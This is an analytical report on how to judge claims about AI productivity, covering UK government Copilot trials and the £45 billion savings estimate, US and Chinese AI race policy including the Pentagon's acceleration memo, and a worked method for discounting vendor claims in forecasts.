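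These are also self-reports, but the department corrected them in a way the larger study did not. Suppose someone spent half an hour using Copilot to make an image that would have taken two hours by hand. If they never used the image, or made it only because they had Copilot, the department counted half an hour as lost instead of an hour and a half as saved. This correction removes most of the distortion from "Cadillac tasks", but it is harsh because it treats every extra task as worthless.

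| Task | Average hours saved, uncorrected | Average hours saved, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The department also watched eleven people do short set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot then marked the results out of 5.

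| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Copilot users made slides much faster, but the slides were full of mistakes. The users were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although the diaries had shown a time saving for that task. So few people took part that one unusually skilled or slow participant could produce gaps like these, and the department treated the results only as a supplement to the diaries.

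### Why the two studies had different headlines

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings were improving productivity, though its data on time saved roughly agree with the other study's figure of 26 minutes. The department did not publish a daily average, but its diaries allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the corrected saving for each task by the number of times people recorded it gives a little over 600 hours for 300 people in one week, or about 25 minutes per person per working day. Without the correction, the same calculation gives more than 50 minutes.

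The main difference between the studies is that the Government Digital Service converted the minutes saved into days and described the result as a benefit, while the Department for Business and Trade looked for signs that the time saved had led to more or better work. Colleagues of Copilot users had not noticed any improvement. Some users said they had used the time for more strategic work, while others had gone to training sessions or taken a walk at lunchtime.

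Citing this evaluation as proof that Copilot did nothing for productivity also overstates the evidence. The Department for Business and Trade wrote that it had not made measuring productivity a key aim and had collected little data on it. Only six people without Copilot took part in the interviews, and a 5% gain in a colleague's output would be hard for them to notice.

### Studies with a comparison group

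The Department for Work and Pensions, which had also taken part in the large trial, later published a better-designed study, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Researchers surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without a licence. After adjusting for differences in job, grade, age and keenness on AI, they estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. By the conversion used above, this is 9.5 days a year instead of 13.

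The adjustment accounts only for differences the survey measured. Licences were given out first come, first served, often through managers or colleagues, so the users may have been more capable or motivated in ways the survey didn't measure. All the answers were self-reported, and nobody surveyed the staff before they got Copilot. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so neither the 19-minute nor the 26-minute estimate can safely be applied to the whole public sector.

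The only randomised trial of office work discussed here used a different tool from Copilot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose either to interpret insurers' reports or to analyse a large set of insurance data, and were then randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

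On the report task, people with AI took 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for those without it, and graders rated the AI group's answers 17% higher. On the data task, the AI group scored 12% lower and took about as long as the other group. Staff who had done worse on a preliminary test gained most from AI on the report task. AI also helped more when the answer was in one part of a report than when people had to gather it from throughout the report.

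Participants timed themselves, but graders marked their answers without knowing who had used AI, so the results on quality are fairly reliable. They match what the Department for Business and Trade saw in the eleven people it observed, where AI improved summaries but worsened data analysis. Together, the two sets of results are good evidence that AI of that period sped up some office work, and that an average across all tasks hid losses on some of them. Models have improved so much since then that the results are a poor guide to how well AI handles spreadsheets in late 2026.

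### The £45 billion estimate

On 2 June 2025 a minister told Parliament that the cross-government trial had used a "robust methodology" and showed the government's commitment to better value for the taxpayer (UK Parliament, 2025). *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025) presents the 26-minute saving alongside the government's aim of saving £45 billion a year across the public sector.

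The £45 billion figure came from the UK government's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, not from the Copilot trial. The review put the unrealised benefits of fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending. According to The Stack, the consultancy Bain & Co. produced the review. It is a coincidence that 26 minutes is also about 6% of a working day, and this doesn't support the estimate, because office workers' time is only part of what the government pays for.

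Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* explains how officials reached the total. They expected £36 billion from simplifying and automating work, £4 billion from moving services to cheaper online channels and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. They studied central government, the health service and the police, then scaled the results up to the whole public sector. This assumes that other bodies, such as councils and schools, could save in similar proportion.

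The £36 billion was the lower end of a range that reached £72 billion. Officials gave no date for the savings and had not yet worked out how much investment they would require. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told a parliamentary committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess", and doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had been achieved. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, was concerned about the lack of a timetable and the reliance on extrapolation.

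Ministers were less careful in public. Dunton (2025) recalled in *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had called the sum a "jackpot". In a press release, the UK government described public services as "missing out on £45 billion in productivity savings", enough to run every primary school for a year. This presented a long-term estimate of possible gains as a current loss. It also treated the whole sum as money, although the review had counted productivity benefits as well as savings. Time saved by civil servants can fund schools only if the government then spends less on something.

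The Treasury did not include the £45 billion in its June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. When a member of Parliament asked why, a Treasury minister replied that the figure was a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

The £45 billion is best described as a speculative estimate that ministers presented too confidently. The 26 minutes was a fair report of what users believed they saved, though the later figure of 19 suggests their estimate was somewhat too high. The inflated claim was that these minutes amounted to a productivity gain, which nobody had measured.

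### What the government had measured by 2026

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* put departments' total efficiencies and savings for the year at £16 billion. About £9.2 billion of this came from efficiencies, meaning departments got the same or more for their money. Technology and digital transformation appears to have been the smallest category of efficiency, at £366 million.

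That is less than 1% of £45 billion, but the comparison is rough. The Treasury put digital redesign of services in another, much larger category, and it counted only gains that departments could express in money, after subtracting the cost of achieving them. The total also covers an early year of a programme with no end date. Departments supplied the figures without an independent audit, and the Treasury did not separate AI from other technology. The total therefore can't show that AI has failed to deliver, but it doesn't support the idea that gains of tens of billions were easy to achieve.

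The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, has begun publishing case studies of how public bodies improve productivity. The first, *Productivity improvement*, is about an AI tool that transcribes probation officers' meetings. The case study treats securing the benefits as a separate step after introducing the tool, a step that the 13-day figure leaves out.

### Savings at home or competition abroad

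Ministers used both figures mainly in response to domestic pressure to cut costs. The Treasury had set departments a 2% target for efficiency, savings and productivity in the autumn of 2024, before either figure appeared. In a remark that Microsoft published, Kyle praised the Copilot results for helping to "make better use of taxpayers’ money". The government's 50-point AI plan of January 2025 also aimed at economic growth, a goal that invites comparison with other countries, but ministers used the 26 minutes and the £45 billion in arguments about the cost of the British state.

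A department also has no rival that will take its work if it adopts AI a year late, so race models hardly apply to it. The pressure to adopt AI comes from the Treasury and voters, and the vendor can add to it. Microsoft promoted the trial in a webinar with the Government Digital Service, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, so the government's evaluation became part of Microsoft's marketing to other customers.

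It is hard to show that the 26-minute figure hurried anyone into adopting AI, because many public servants had started using it earlier. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 68% of the 3,362 public sector workers surveyed in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the European Union had used generative AI at work by March 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff the free version of Copilot that April, two months before the figure came out.

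There is also no evidence that departments dropped safeguards because of it. But the Department for Business and Trade found that staff checked Copilot's work unevenly. For about half of the emails in the diaries, people spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot, and 22% of respondents had seen it present false information as fact during the pilot. Less checking may be harmless when Copilot has only tidied the grammar of an email. It would matter more if managers counted the 26 minutes as spare capacity and cut staff to match, since some of that time may have been saved by checking less.

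## Growth promises and race rhetoric in the United States and China

British ministers used AI savings to argue about the cost of the state, while American officials talk about AI mainly as a race with China. A country might want to win that race for three reasons. AI could make it richer, strengthen its armed forces, or lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Superintelligence might give whoever controls it a permanent lead.

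Economic growth is the weakest of these reasons to race. Americans do not become poorer when Chinese workers become more productive, and may gain from cheaper imports, although companies in the two countries compete for the same customers. Military strength, by contrast, matters only relative to a rival's. The models of races predict the most risk-taking when a race is highly decisive, as it would be if the first country to build superintelligence kept its lead permanently.

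### What the official plans promise

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing AI development as a race. In the introduction, three of President Donald Trump's senior advisers wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They compared the contest to the space race and promised a simultaneous industrial revolution, information revolution and renaissance. They gave no figure for growth or productivity and did not mention superintelligence. But they wanted federal agencies to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks, which suggests they knew that good evidence was lacking.

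According to the plan, slow adoption holds AI back more than any shortage of good models does. The plan calls for regular comparisons of AI adoption by the security agencies of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries, so that American agencies can adjust their own use. These comparisons could make pressure to adopt AI part of government policy, because an agency could be judged "behind" before anyone knew whether the other side's AI was useful.

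China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. It aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The council also expects a revolutionary leap in productive forces, but doesn't say how large. Like Amazon's weekly usage target, the plan's targets don't measure productivity gains, since a factory that installs an AI agent counts towards them whether or not it produces more.

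In January 2026 the US Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), examining whether AI could separate rich countries from poor ones as the Industrial Revolution did. The council defined superintelligence but did not analyse AI that can do every human task. That same month the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first".

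| Document | Economic growth | Military advantage | Superintelligence | Figure for AI's effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Prominent | Prominent | Absent | None |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Main subject | Marginal | Defined, then set aside | Forecasts from 1% to over 45% of GDP |
| Department of War | Marginal | Main subject | Absent | None |
| China's AI Plus | Main subject | Absent | Absent | None, only adoption targets |

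AI Plus is a civilian plan, so the absence of weapons from it is little evidence about China's military aims. Officials in both countries may also have worried about superintelligence without writing it down. But the public arguments for speed in these four texts are about growth and military power, and only the economists quantify the growth.

### From 1% to more than 45%

The forecasts the council collected vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, while Aldasoro and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, expect 20% to 45%. The consultancy Oxford Economics and the bank Goldman Sachs fall in between. Yearly rates would make the forecasts easier to compare with growth statistics.

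| Forecast | Total gain in GDP | Period | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% | 8 years | 0.2–0.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs (world) | 7% | 10 years | 0.7 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 10 years | 1.8–3.8 points |

The council summarises the range as 1% to "more than 45 percent", which mixes two kinds of number. None of the forecasts for the level of GDP exceeds 45%. The words "more than" seem to come from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated that an economy could grow by 45% a year if machines did all human work, a case the council had set aside.

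The council also calculated that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, which it described as "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates". It does not rule them out, because Acemoglu's forecast is about how much more the economy will produce by using AI, while the 1.3% is about money spent on building it. A country could spend 1.3% of its GDP on data centres and end up only 1% richer.

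The figure is also easy to misread. An annualised rate of 1.3% over six months means a rise of about 0.65%, yet a footnote gives 1.3% as the effect on the level of GDP. According to the same footnote, the figure comes before any productivity gains. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, repeated the argument in April. The 1.3% may be a fair estimate of spending, but the council inflated it by using it as evidence of how much AI will raise output.

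### Why building data centres is not a productivity gain

Productivity is output per hour of work. GDP counts the construction of a data centre when it happens, even if nobody ever uses the building to get more done. The standard sum is

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by only $25 million. Any productivity gain comes later, when people use the computers to produce more per hour.

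*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) applied this to the whole country. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend (coincidentally the same figure as the council's). Furman assumed that three-quarters of it was imported. The simulation showed that the construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

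The stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%. If data-centre spending stopped and the AI share gains disappeared, growth in Furman's model would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year, whereas a real productivity gain would remain after construction stopped.

Furman warns that this is one model and not the definitive truth, but Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment in 2025 added much more to demand than to GDP growth. An earlier calculation by Furman, reported by Lichtenberg (2025) in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, subtracted data centres and information technology from growth in early 2025 and left just 0.1%, annualised. That result gave a more dramatic impression, but subtracting some categories of spending doesn't show how the economy would have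 developed without them.

Furman sees signs of a productivity gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". In July 2026 he put AI's total contribution to productivity since 2019 at perhaps half a percentage point, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. If all of that came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI has added about 0.14 points a year. This is within Acemoglu's range and about a fifth of what Goldman Sachs's forecast requires.

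American productivity has grown faster since mid-2022, at about 2.2% a year, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). But the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it alone. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also attributes the recent rise mostly to earlier causes.

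Some of the improvement may not come from technology. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that excludes gains from adding equipment or working people and machines harder. That measure rose just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose about 2.5%.

Other studies find some productivity gains. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no link across the economy but a gain of about 30% in two specific uses. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports a positive effect in its main model, though the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI spread.

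None of this refutes the larger forecasts, which run into the 2030s. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting effects are likely. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. If AI caused all of that increase, its effect would be bigger than Goldman Sachs forecast. Furman rejects the hope of some in Silicon Valley for growth of 10% a year.

### Speed as a military rule

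The Pentagon's strategy of 9 January 2026 doesn't depend on any of these figures. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk.

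Hegseth issued several orders based on this judgement. He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. A new "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. The "blockers" to eliminate included testing, evaluation and certification, as well as data-sharing rules and hiring policies. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying such barriers are "now treated as operational risks".

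*The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in Inkstick, objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by reliability. This slightly overstates the case, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But future funding will depend mainly on figures for usage and impact, and usage is much easier to count. Commanders may also have their funding reviewed if their exercises don't make meaningful use of AI. These incentives are stronger than those faced by Amazon staff who ran pointless tasks to raise their token counts.

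The Defense One headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the change. Hegseth kept the phrase "responsible AI" but used it to demand models without "ideological tuning" and contracts that allow any lawful use.

This is stronger evidence of race thinking loosening safeguards than anything in the company cases, because a government wrote down both the reason and the order. It shows that the board has permission to waive safety tests, but doesn't show that it has waived one.

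### The race as an argument against rules

American companies and officials have repeatedly cited the race with China to oppose regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws, arguing that China would benefit if American companies faced burdensome rules. In the Action Plan that July, Trump's advisers wrote that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" for America to keep its lead. They praised Trump for cancelling President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. They also wanted to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, though they accepted that states could pass "prudent" ones.

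Companies welcomed the plan in statements collected by the American Presidency Project. Aaron Levie of Box praised its "clear" mission to win the race and its removal of roadblocks. Levie did not mention output in his statement, and the prediction of a tenfold productivity gap came more than a year later.

Supporters of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would help China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win the AI race. The order mentions trillions of dollars of investment but no gain in productivity.

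The Council of Economic Advisers came closest to supporting the case against regulation with a productivity figure. Immediately after describing Trump's orders on data-centre permits and state AI laws, its economists wrote that deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades. This estimate covers deregulation throughout the economy, though a hurried reader would take it as the benefit of removing AI rules. It comes from a June 2025 study, which predates both orders.

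The race argument did not depend on a productivity figure. Its supporters mostly claimed that rules would slow American companies enough to matter, without estimating by how much. A requirement to report test results might delay a laboratory by a few days and a licensing system might delay it by months, but the argument is the same for both.

### The critics and the reply

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, makes the fullest case that this rhetoric damages safety. Engineers of dangerous systems traditionally first set a limit on acceptable risk and then have to show that a design meets it. In civil aviation, for example, a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have replaced such limits with vaguer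 ideas of safety, and have used a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk.

Hegseth's memo, written months later, fits this description well. It sets no threshold for "imperfect alignment," so nobody can say when a system is too imperfect to use. Under the memo, officials must judge whether a weapon is more dangerous than falling behind, rather than whether it is safe enough, as in the older approach. An official who fears China enough can always conclude that the weapon is not more dangerous.

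More generally, the arms-race metaphor wrongly implies that every use of AI is a weapon. A hospital gains nothing from deploying an unreliable diagnostic tool before a Chinese hospital does. The metaphor can also become true if each side hurries because the other talks of winning.

Defenders of urgency can reply that they don't need exaggerated claims, because AI is improving fast. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times as efficient each year. They also give the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. The competition is real too. By the council's figures, the United States had about 74% of the world's computing power for AI in May 2025, yet the best models from seven countries, including China, were within 11 months of one another, a lead short enough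 that it could disappear during a long regulatory delay.

This reply justifies urgency. Productivity statistics are the wrong evidence for judging AI's military value, so low measured growth does not show that AI is militarily useless. But the reply doesn't justify skipping tests. A more capable model can do more damage when it fails, and an army that deploys a faulty one has not gained on its rival. The Action Plan accepted part of this when it called for research into why models behave unpredictably, on the grounds that the military could then use them more.

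### Guardrails and human control in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, officials in the United States and China were discussing superintelligence. Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on it, and in October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence. In November, *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of China's Communist Party, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Officials cited superintelligence as a reason for caution as well as for speed.

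Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation.

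Trump had told reporters earlier in November that guardrails were acceptable as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar conditional promises about their competitors. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported. The two positions are compatible if "guardrails" means a few limits that both countries accept and "regulation" means rules that bind only American companies. Without a published agreement, it is unclear what either leader would give up.

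The main argument for this race is fear of a rival's military and technological lead, and productivity claims are a supporting one. The Pentagon's strategy would be the same if every growth forecast in the council's table were cut in half, and Trump's condition for accepting guardrails concerns China's position, not American output. Growth matters more in China's AI Plus plan, which sets targets for domestic AI use and puts little emphasis on beating rivals.

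Promises of growth still help politicians defend the cost of the race, and they make regulation look expensive. Better statistics could weaken both arguments, but they would probably do little to slow either government while each believes the other might get ahead.

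## How forecasters should discount a productivity claim

Forecasters can't simply ignore productivity claims, because the companies that publish them often know things outsiders don't. Discounting a claim means reducing either the size of the gain or the weight the claim gets in a forecast. The size should shrink if the figure covers only part of people's work. The weight should shrink if the source would probably have announced a large gain in any case. In practice this takes five steps:

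1. Name the quantity. "Three times faster" may refer to a few tasks, to the amount of code, or to the value of everything a person does.
2. Find out how the source measured it, on which people and with which models.
3. Convert the gain from the task to the whole job, and from the job to the organisation.
4. Ask which way the measurement is likely to be wrong. It may be too low.
5. Update the forecast, starting from what seemed likely before the claim.

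### Converting a threefold speed-up

Suppose a vendor claims that AI makes engineers three times faster. The example is invented, though the median worker in METR's survey reported the same speed-up. Suppose also that the claim is true of coding, and that coding used to fill 40% of the engineers' time. Their old work now takes

0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 3 = 0.733

of the time it used to take. In the same hours they can therefore do 1 ÷ 0.733 = 1.36 times as much, a gain of 36%.

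Cunningham's formulas give this as the lowest possible result if people divide their time sensibly, and it applies when the rest of the job has to keep pace with the coding. The highest is the full factor of 3, which applies when code can replace everything else in the job. An engineer who still spends 40% of the day on coding falls in between, at 3^0.4, or about 1.55.

The 40% must be the share of time engineers spent coding before they had AI. If it is the share they spend on coding now, the calculation becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, which measures uplift on new tasks and counts "Cadillac tasks" in full. A vendor who doesn't say when the share was measured can therefore report 1.8 instead of 1.36 without changing any other number.

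| Share of time spent coding | Gain on the old work (share from before AI) | Gain if the division of time stays the same | Gain on the present work (share from now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.93 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 2.41 | 2.6 |

For output to double with the old mix of work, coding would need to have taken up 75% of the engineers' time. If it had taken up 40%, even instant coding would raise output to only 1.67 times its previous level.

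The organisation gains even less. Suppose engineering takes half the time needed to get a new feature to customers, and design, legal approval and other teams' checks take the rest. Making engineering 1.36 times as fast speeds up the whole process by 15%. If the extra code also makes the checks and approvals take 10% longer, the gain falls to 9%. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, so an estimate that includes this delay is more realistic. Research at an AI laboratory also depends on computing power, so Kwa estimated a researcher uplift of about 2.5 but expected overall research to be less than twice as fast.

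### Which models, and which way the error runs

A productivity figure can go out of date within months. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which every participant tried to make the same model-training script run faster. METR gave each participant eight hours of active working time and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

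Both groups had AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with none. It also covered a single task with an obvious score, and the gap could be much smaller on work where success is harder to define. But if changing the model can matter this much on even one task, a productivity claim that doesn't name the model is hard to use. A rough measurement of current tools may also be a better guide to their effects than a careful trial of last year's tools.

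The design avoids two problems with METR's earlier trials, in which participants had to do some work without AI and could choose their tasks. Because of these problems, METR regards the result of its second trial as a likely lower bound. Forecasters who discount vendors' figures for bias should also adjust a figure like this upwards.

### Using transcripts as a ceiling

Records of what people did with AI can help set an upper limit on believable productivity claims. METR's transcript study compared the time that seven of its staff spent on their work with the time the same work would have taken without AI, and estimated that AI saved them time by a factor of 1.5 to 13.

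The researcher measured the time spent by counting every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message to Claude Code, and counted each window once even if several agents were running. The researcher got the time without AI by using one language model to shorten the transcripts and another to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed. That estimate covered only work that succeeded, so failed attempts, abandoned ideas and time spent setting up agents counted as zero.

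These rules remove some exaggeration, but several sources of it remain. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It compared the staff with a general engineer, although specialists would have been faster at their own work. When the researcher checked the model's estimates against 34 made by people, they were typically within a factor of two or three, more often above than below. When several staff members estimated their own savings at the end of the day, every answer was lower than the model's. The ten-minute windows probably add to the exaggeration, because someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing appears to have spent no time on it.

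METR calls the upper bound "soft" because a person could gain more from AI in work the transcripts don't cover, though it considers this unlikely for its staff.

Such a range does little to confirm or refute the invented claim of a threefold gain, because 3 lies well inside it. It would count against a claim that engineers in general had become twenty times as productive, but data from seven people at one organisation in January 2026 can't rule out a gain that large with later models.

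The transcripts also suggest why some people gain so much more than others. The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once on active days, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. It is unclear how much of the saving is real, because people may give their least important jobs to a second or third agent.

### Asking better questions

Surveys will remain common because they are cheap and companies can run them on staff whose work they would never show to outsiders. METR makes two main recommendations to AI companies that use surveys to track how much AI speeds up research. The first is to define the question carefully and ask about the value of people's work instead of its speed. The second is to ask managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more valuable employees' work has become. METR expects these people to give better-grounded answers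 than individual researchers because they already have to decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile. It adds that companies need large enough samples.

The advice about wording is well supported, because the same people gave much higher answers about speed than about value. The advice about managers is more doubtful because, although they see more of the results, they may have to defend the budget. American finance chiefs' general impressions of AI were also far more favourable than their specific answers about revenue and staff. A company could ask both groups and publish both results.

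METR also asked people how much money AI was worth to them, and the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and partly because employers, not workers, get most of the benefit from extra output. It suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. It would also like to survey the same people again to compare the gains they forecast for March 2027 with the gains they report then.

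### How far to move a forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new coding tool gives an overall uplift of at least 2. If it does, there is a 90% chance that the vendor will announce a large gain. If it doesn't, the chance is still 60%. The vendor need not be lying in the second case, since a tool can triple coding speed and leave overall uplift well below 2.

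In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such tools, 200 give an uplift of at least 2, and 180 of those get an impressive announcement. The other 800 fall short, but 480 of them get one too. Of the 660 tools with impressive announcements, then, 180 give an uplift of at least 2, which is 27%. The announcement has raised the forecaster's belief from 20% to 27%.

A good trial is much stronger evidence. Suppose it gives a favourable result with a probability of 0.8 if a tool's uplift is at least 2, and 0.1 if it isn't. Then 160 of the 200 tools with that uplift and 80 of the 800 others pass, so a forecaster who has seen only the trial result should give the claim a probability of 67%.

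| What the forecaster learns | Tools with uplift of at least 2 | Tools with less | Probability of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The vendor announces a large gain | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| The vendor announces no large gain | 20 | 320 | 6% |
| A trial gives a favourable result | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Both the announcement and the favourable trial | 144 | 48 | 75% |

The lack of an announcement from a vendor is stronger evidence here than an announcement. Almost every vendor with a very good tool would advertise it, so if a vendor announces nothing, forecasters should cut their probability that it has such a tool by more than two-thirds.

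The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

The announcement has a probability of 0.9 if the productivity claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The trial multiplies them by 8. The weight a report deserves depends on how much less likely the source would be to make it if the claim were false. A motive to exaggerate brings the two probabilities closer together, so the report should change the forecast less.

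Repetition adds little for the same reason. Once a vendor has announced a gain, it will repeat the figure in its advertisements and on its earnings calls whether or not the figure is right, so each repeat multiplies the odds by about 1. A forecaster who mistook five announcements for five independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and arrive at 65%, almost as high as after the trial. GitHub's 55% figure reached the public through a blog post, a product page and Microsoft's chief executive, but it came from one experiment with 95 freelancers. A second claim from the same source deserves much weight only if it rests on a new measurement that could have come out badly.

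### Why no single discount works

Halving every figure from a company that sells AI is an unreliable discount, because productivity claims can be wrong by different amounts and in either direction. Half of Nadella's 55% figure for Copilot is close to the 26% gain that trials at three companies later found, but the match is a coincidence. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. Halving that estimate still gives a saving, whereas METR measured a loss. Freelancers using Copilot thought it had made them 35% more productive but had gained much more, so halving their estimate would make it less accurate.

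A fixed discount is most harmful when the source has a reason to give a low figure. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. A forecaster who discounted that figure would have moved further from the estimate METR published in November.

The right discount can differ between two statements by the same company. Redwood Research put little trust in Dario Amodei's offhand remarks about how much code AI was writing at Anthropic, but believed specific and precise claims in the company's system cards, because more people and procedures help keep false claims out of them. If the gain in the example above appeared in a similar formal document, and the chance of finding it there if it were false was 0.2 instead of 0.6, the forecaster's belief would rise from 20% to 53%.

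Estimating these probabilities takes judgement, and reasonable people will choose different ones. But they can investigate what they disagree about, such as how often a company has published disappointing results about its own products.

### What a claim reveals about rivals

The calculation so far concerns whether AI has the claimed effect. A forecaster may instead want to know what competitors will do next, and even a false claim can be good evidence of that if the competitors believe it. Although Khrushchev's boasts were poor evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had, they gave forecasters good reason to expect the United States to build more missiles.

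Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of companies in an industry would buy a coding tool within a year anyway, and that 60% of those that believe a rival's claim would do so. If half of them believe it, 45% will buy, whether or not the claim is true. A forecaster should therefore estimate both the real gain and how many decision-makers accept the advertised one, and should expect the two to change independently.

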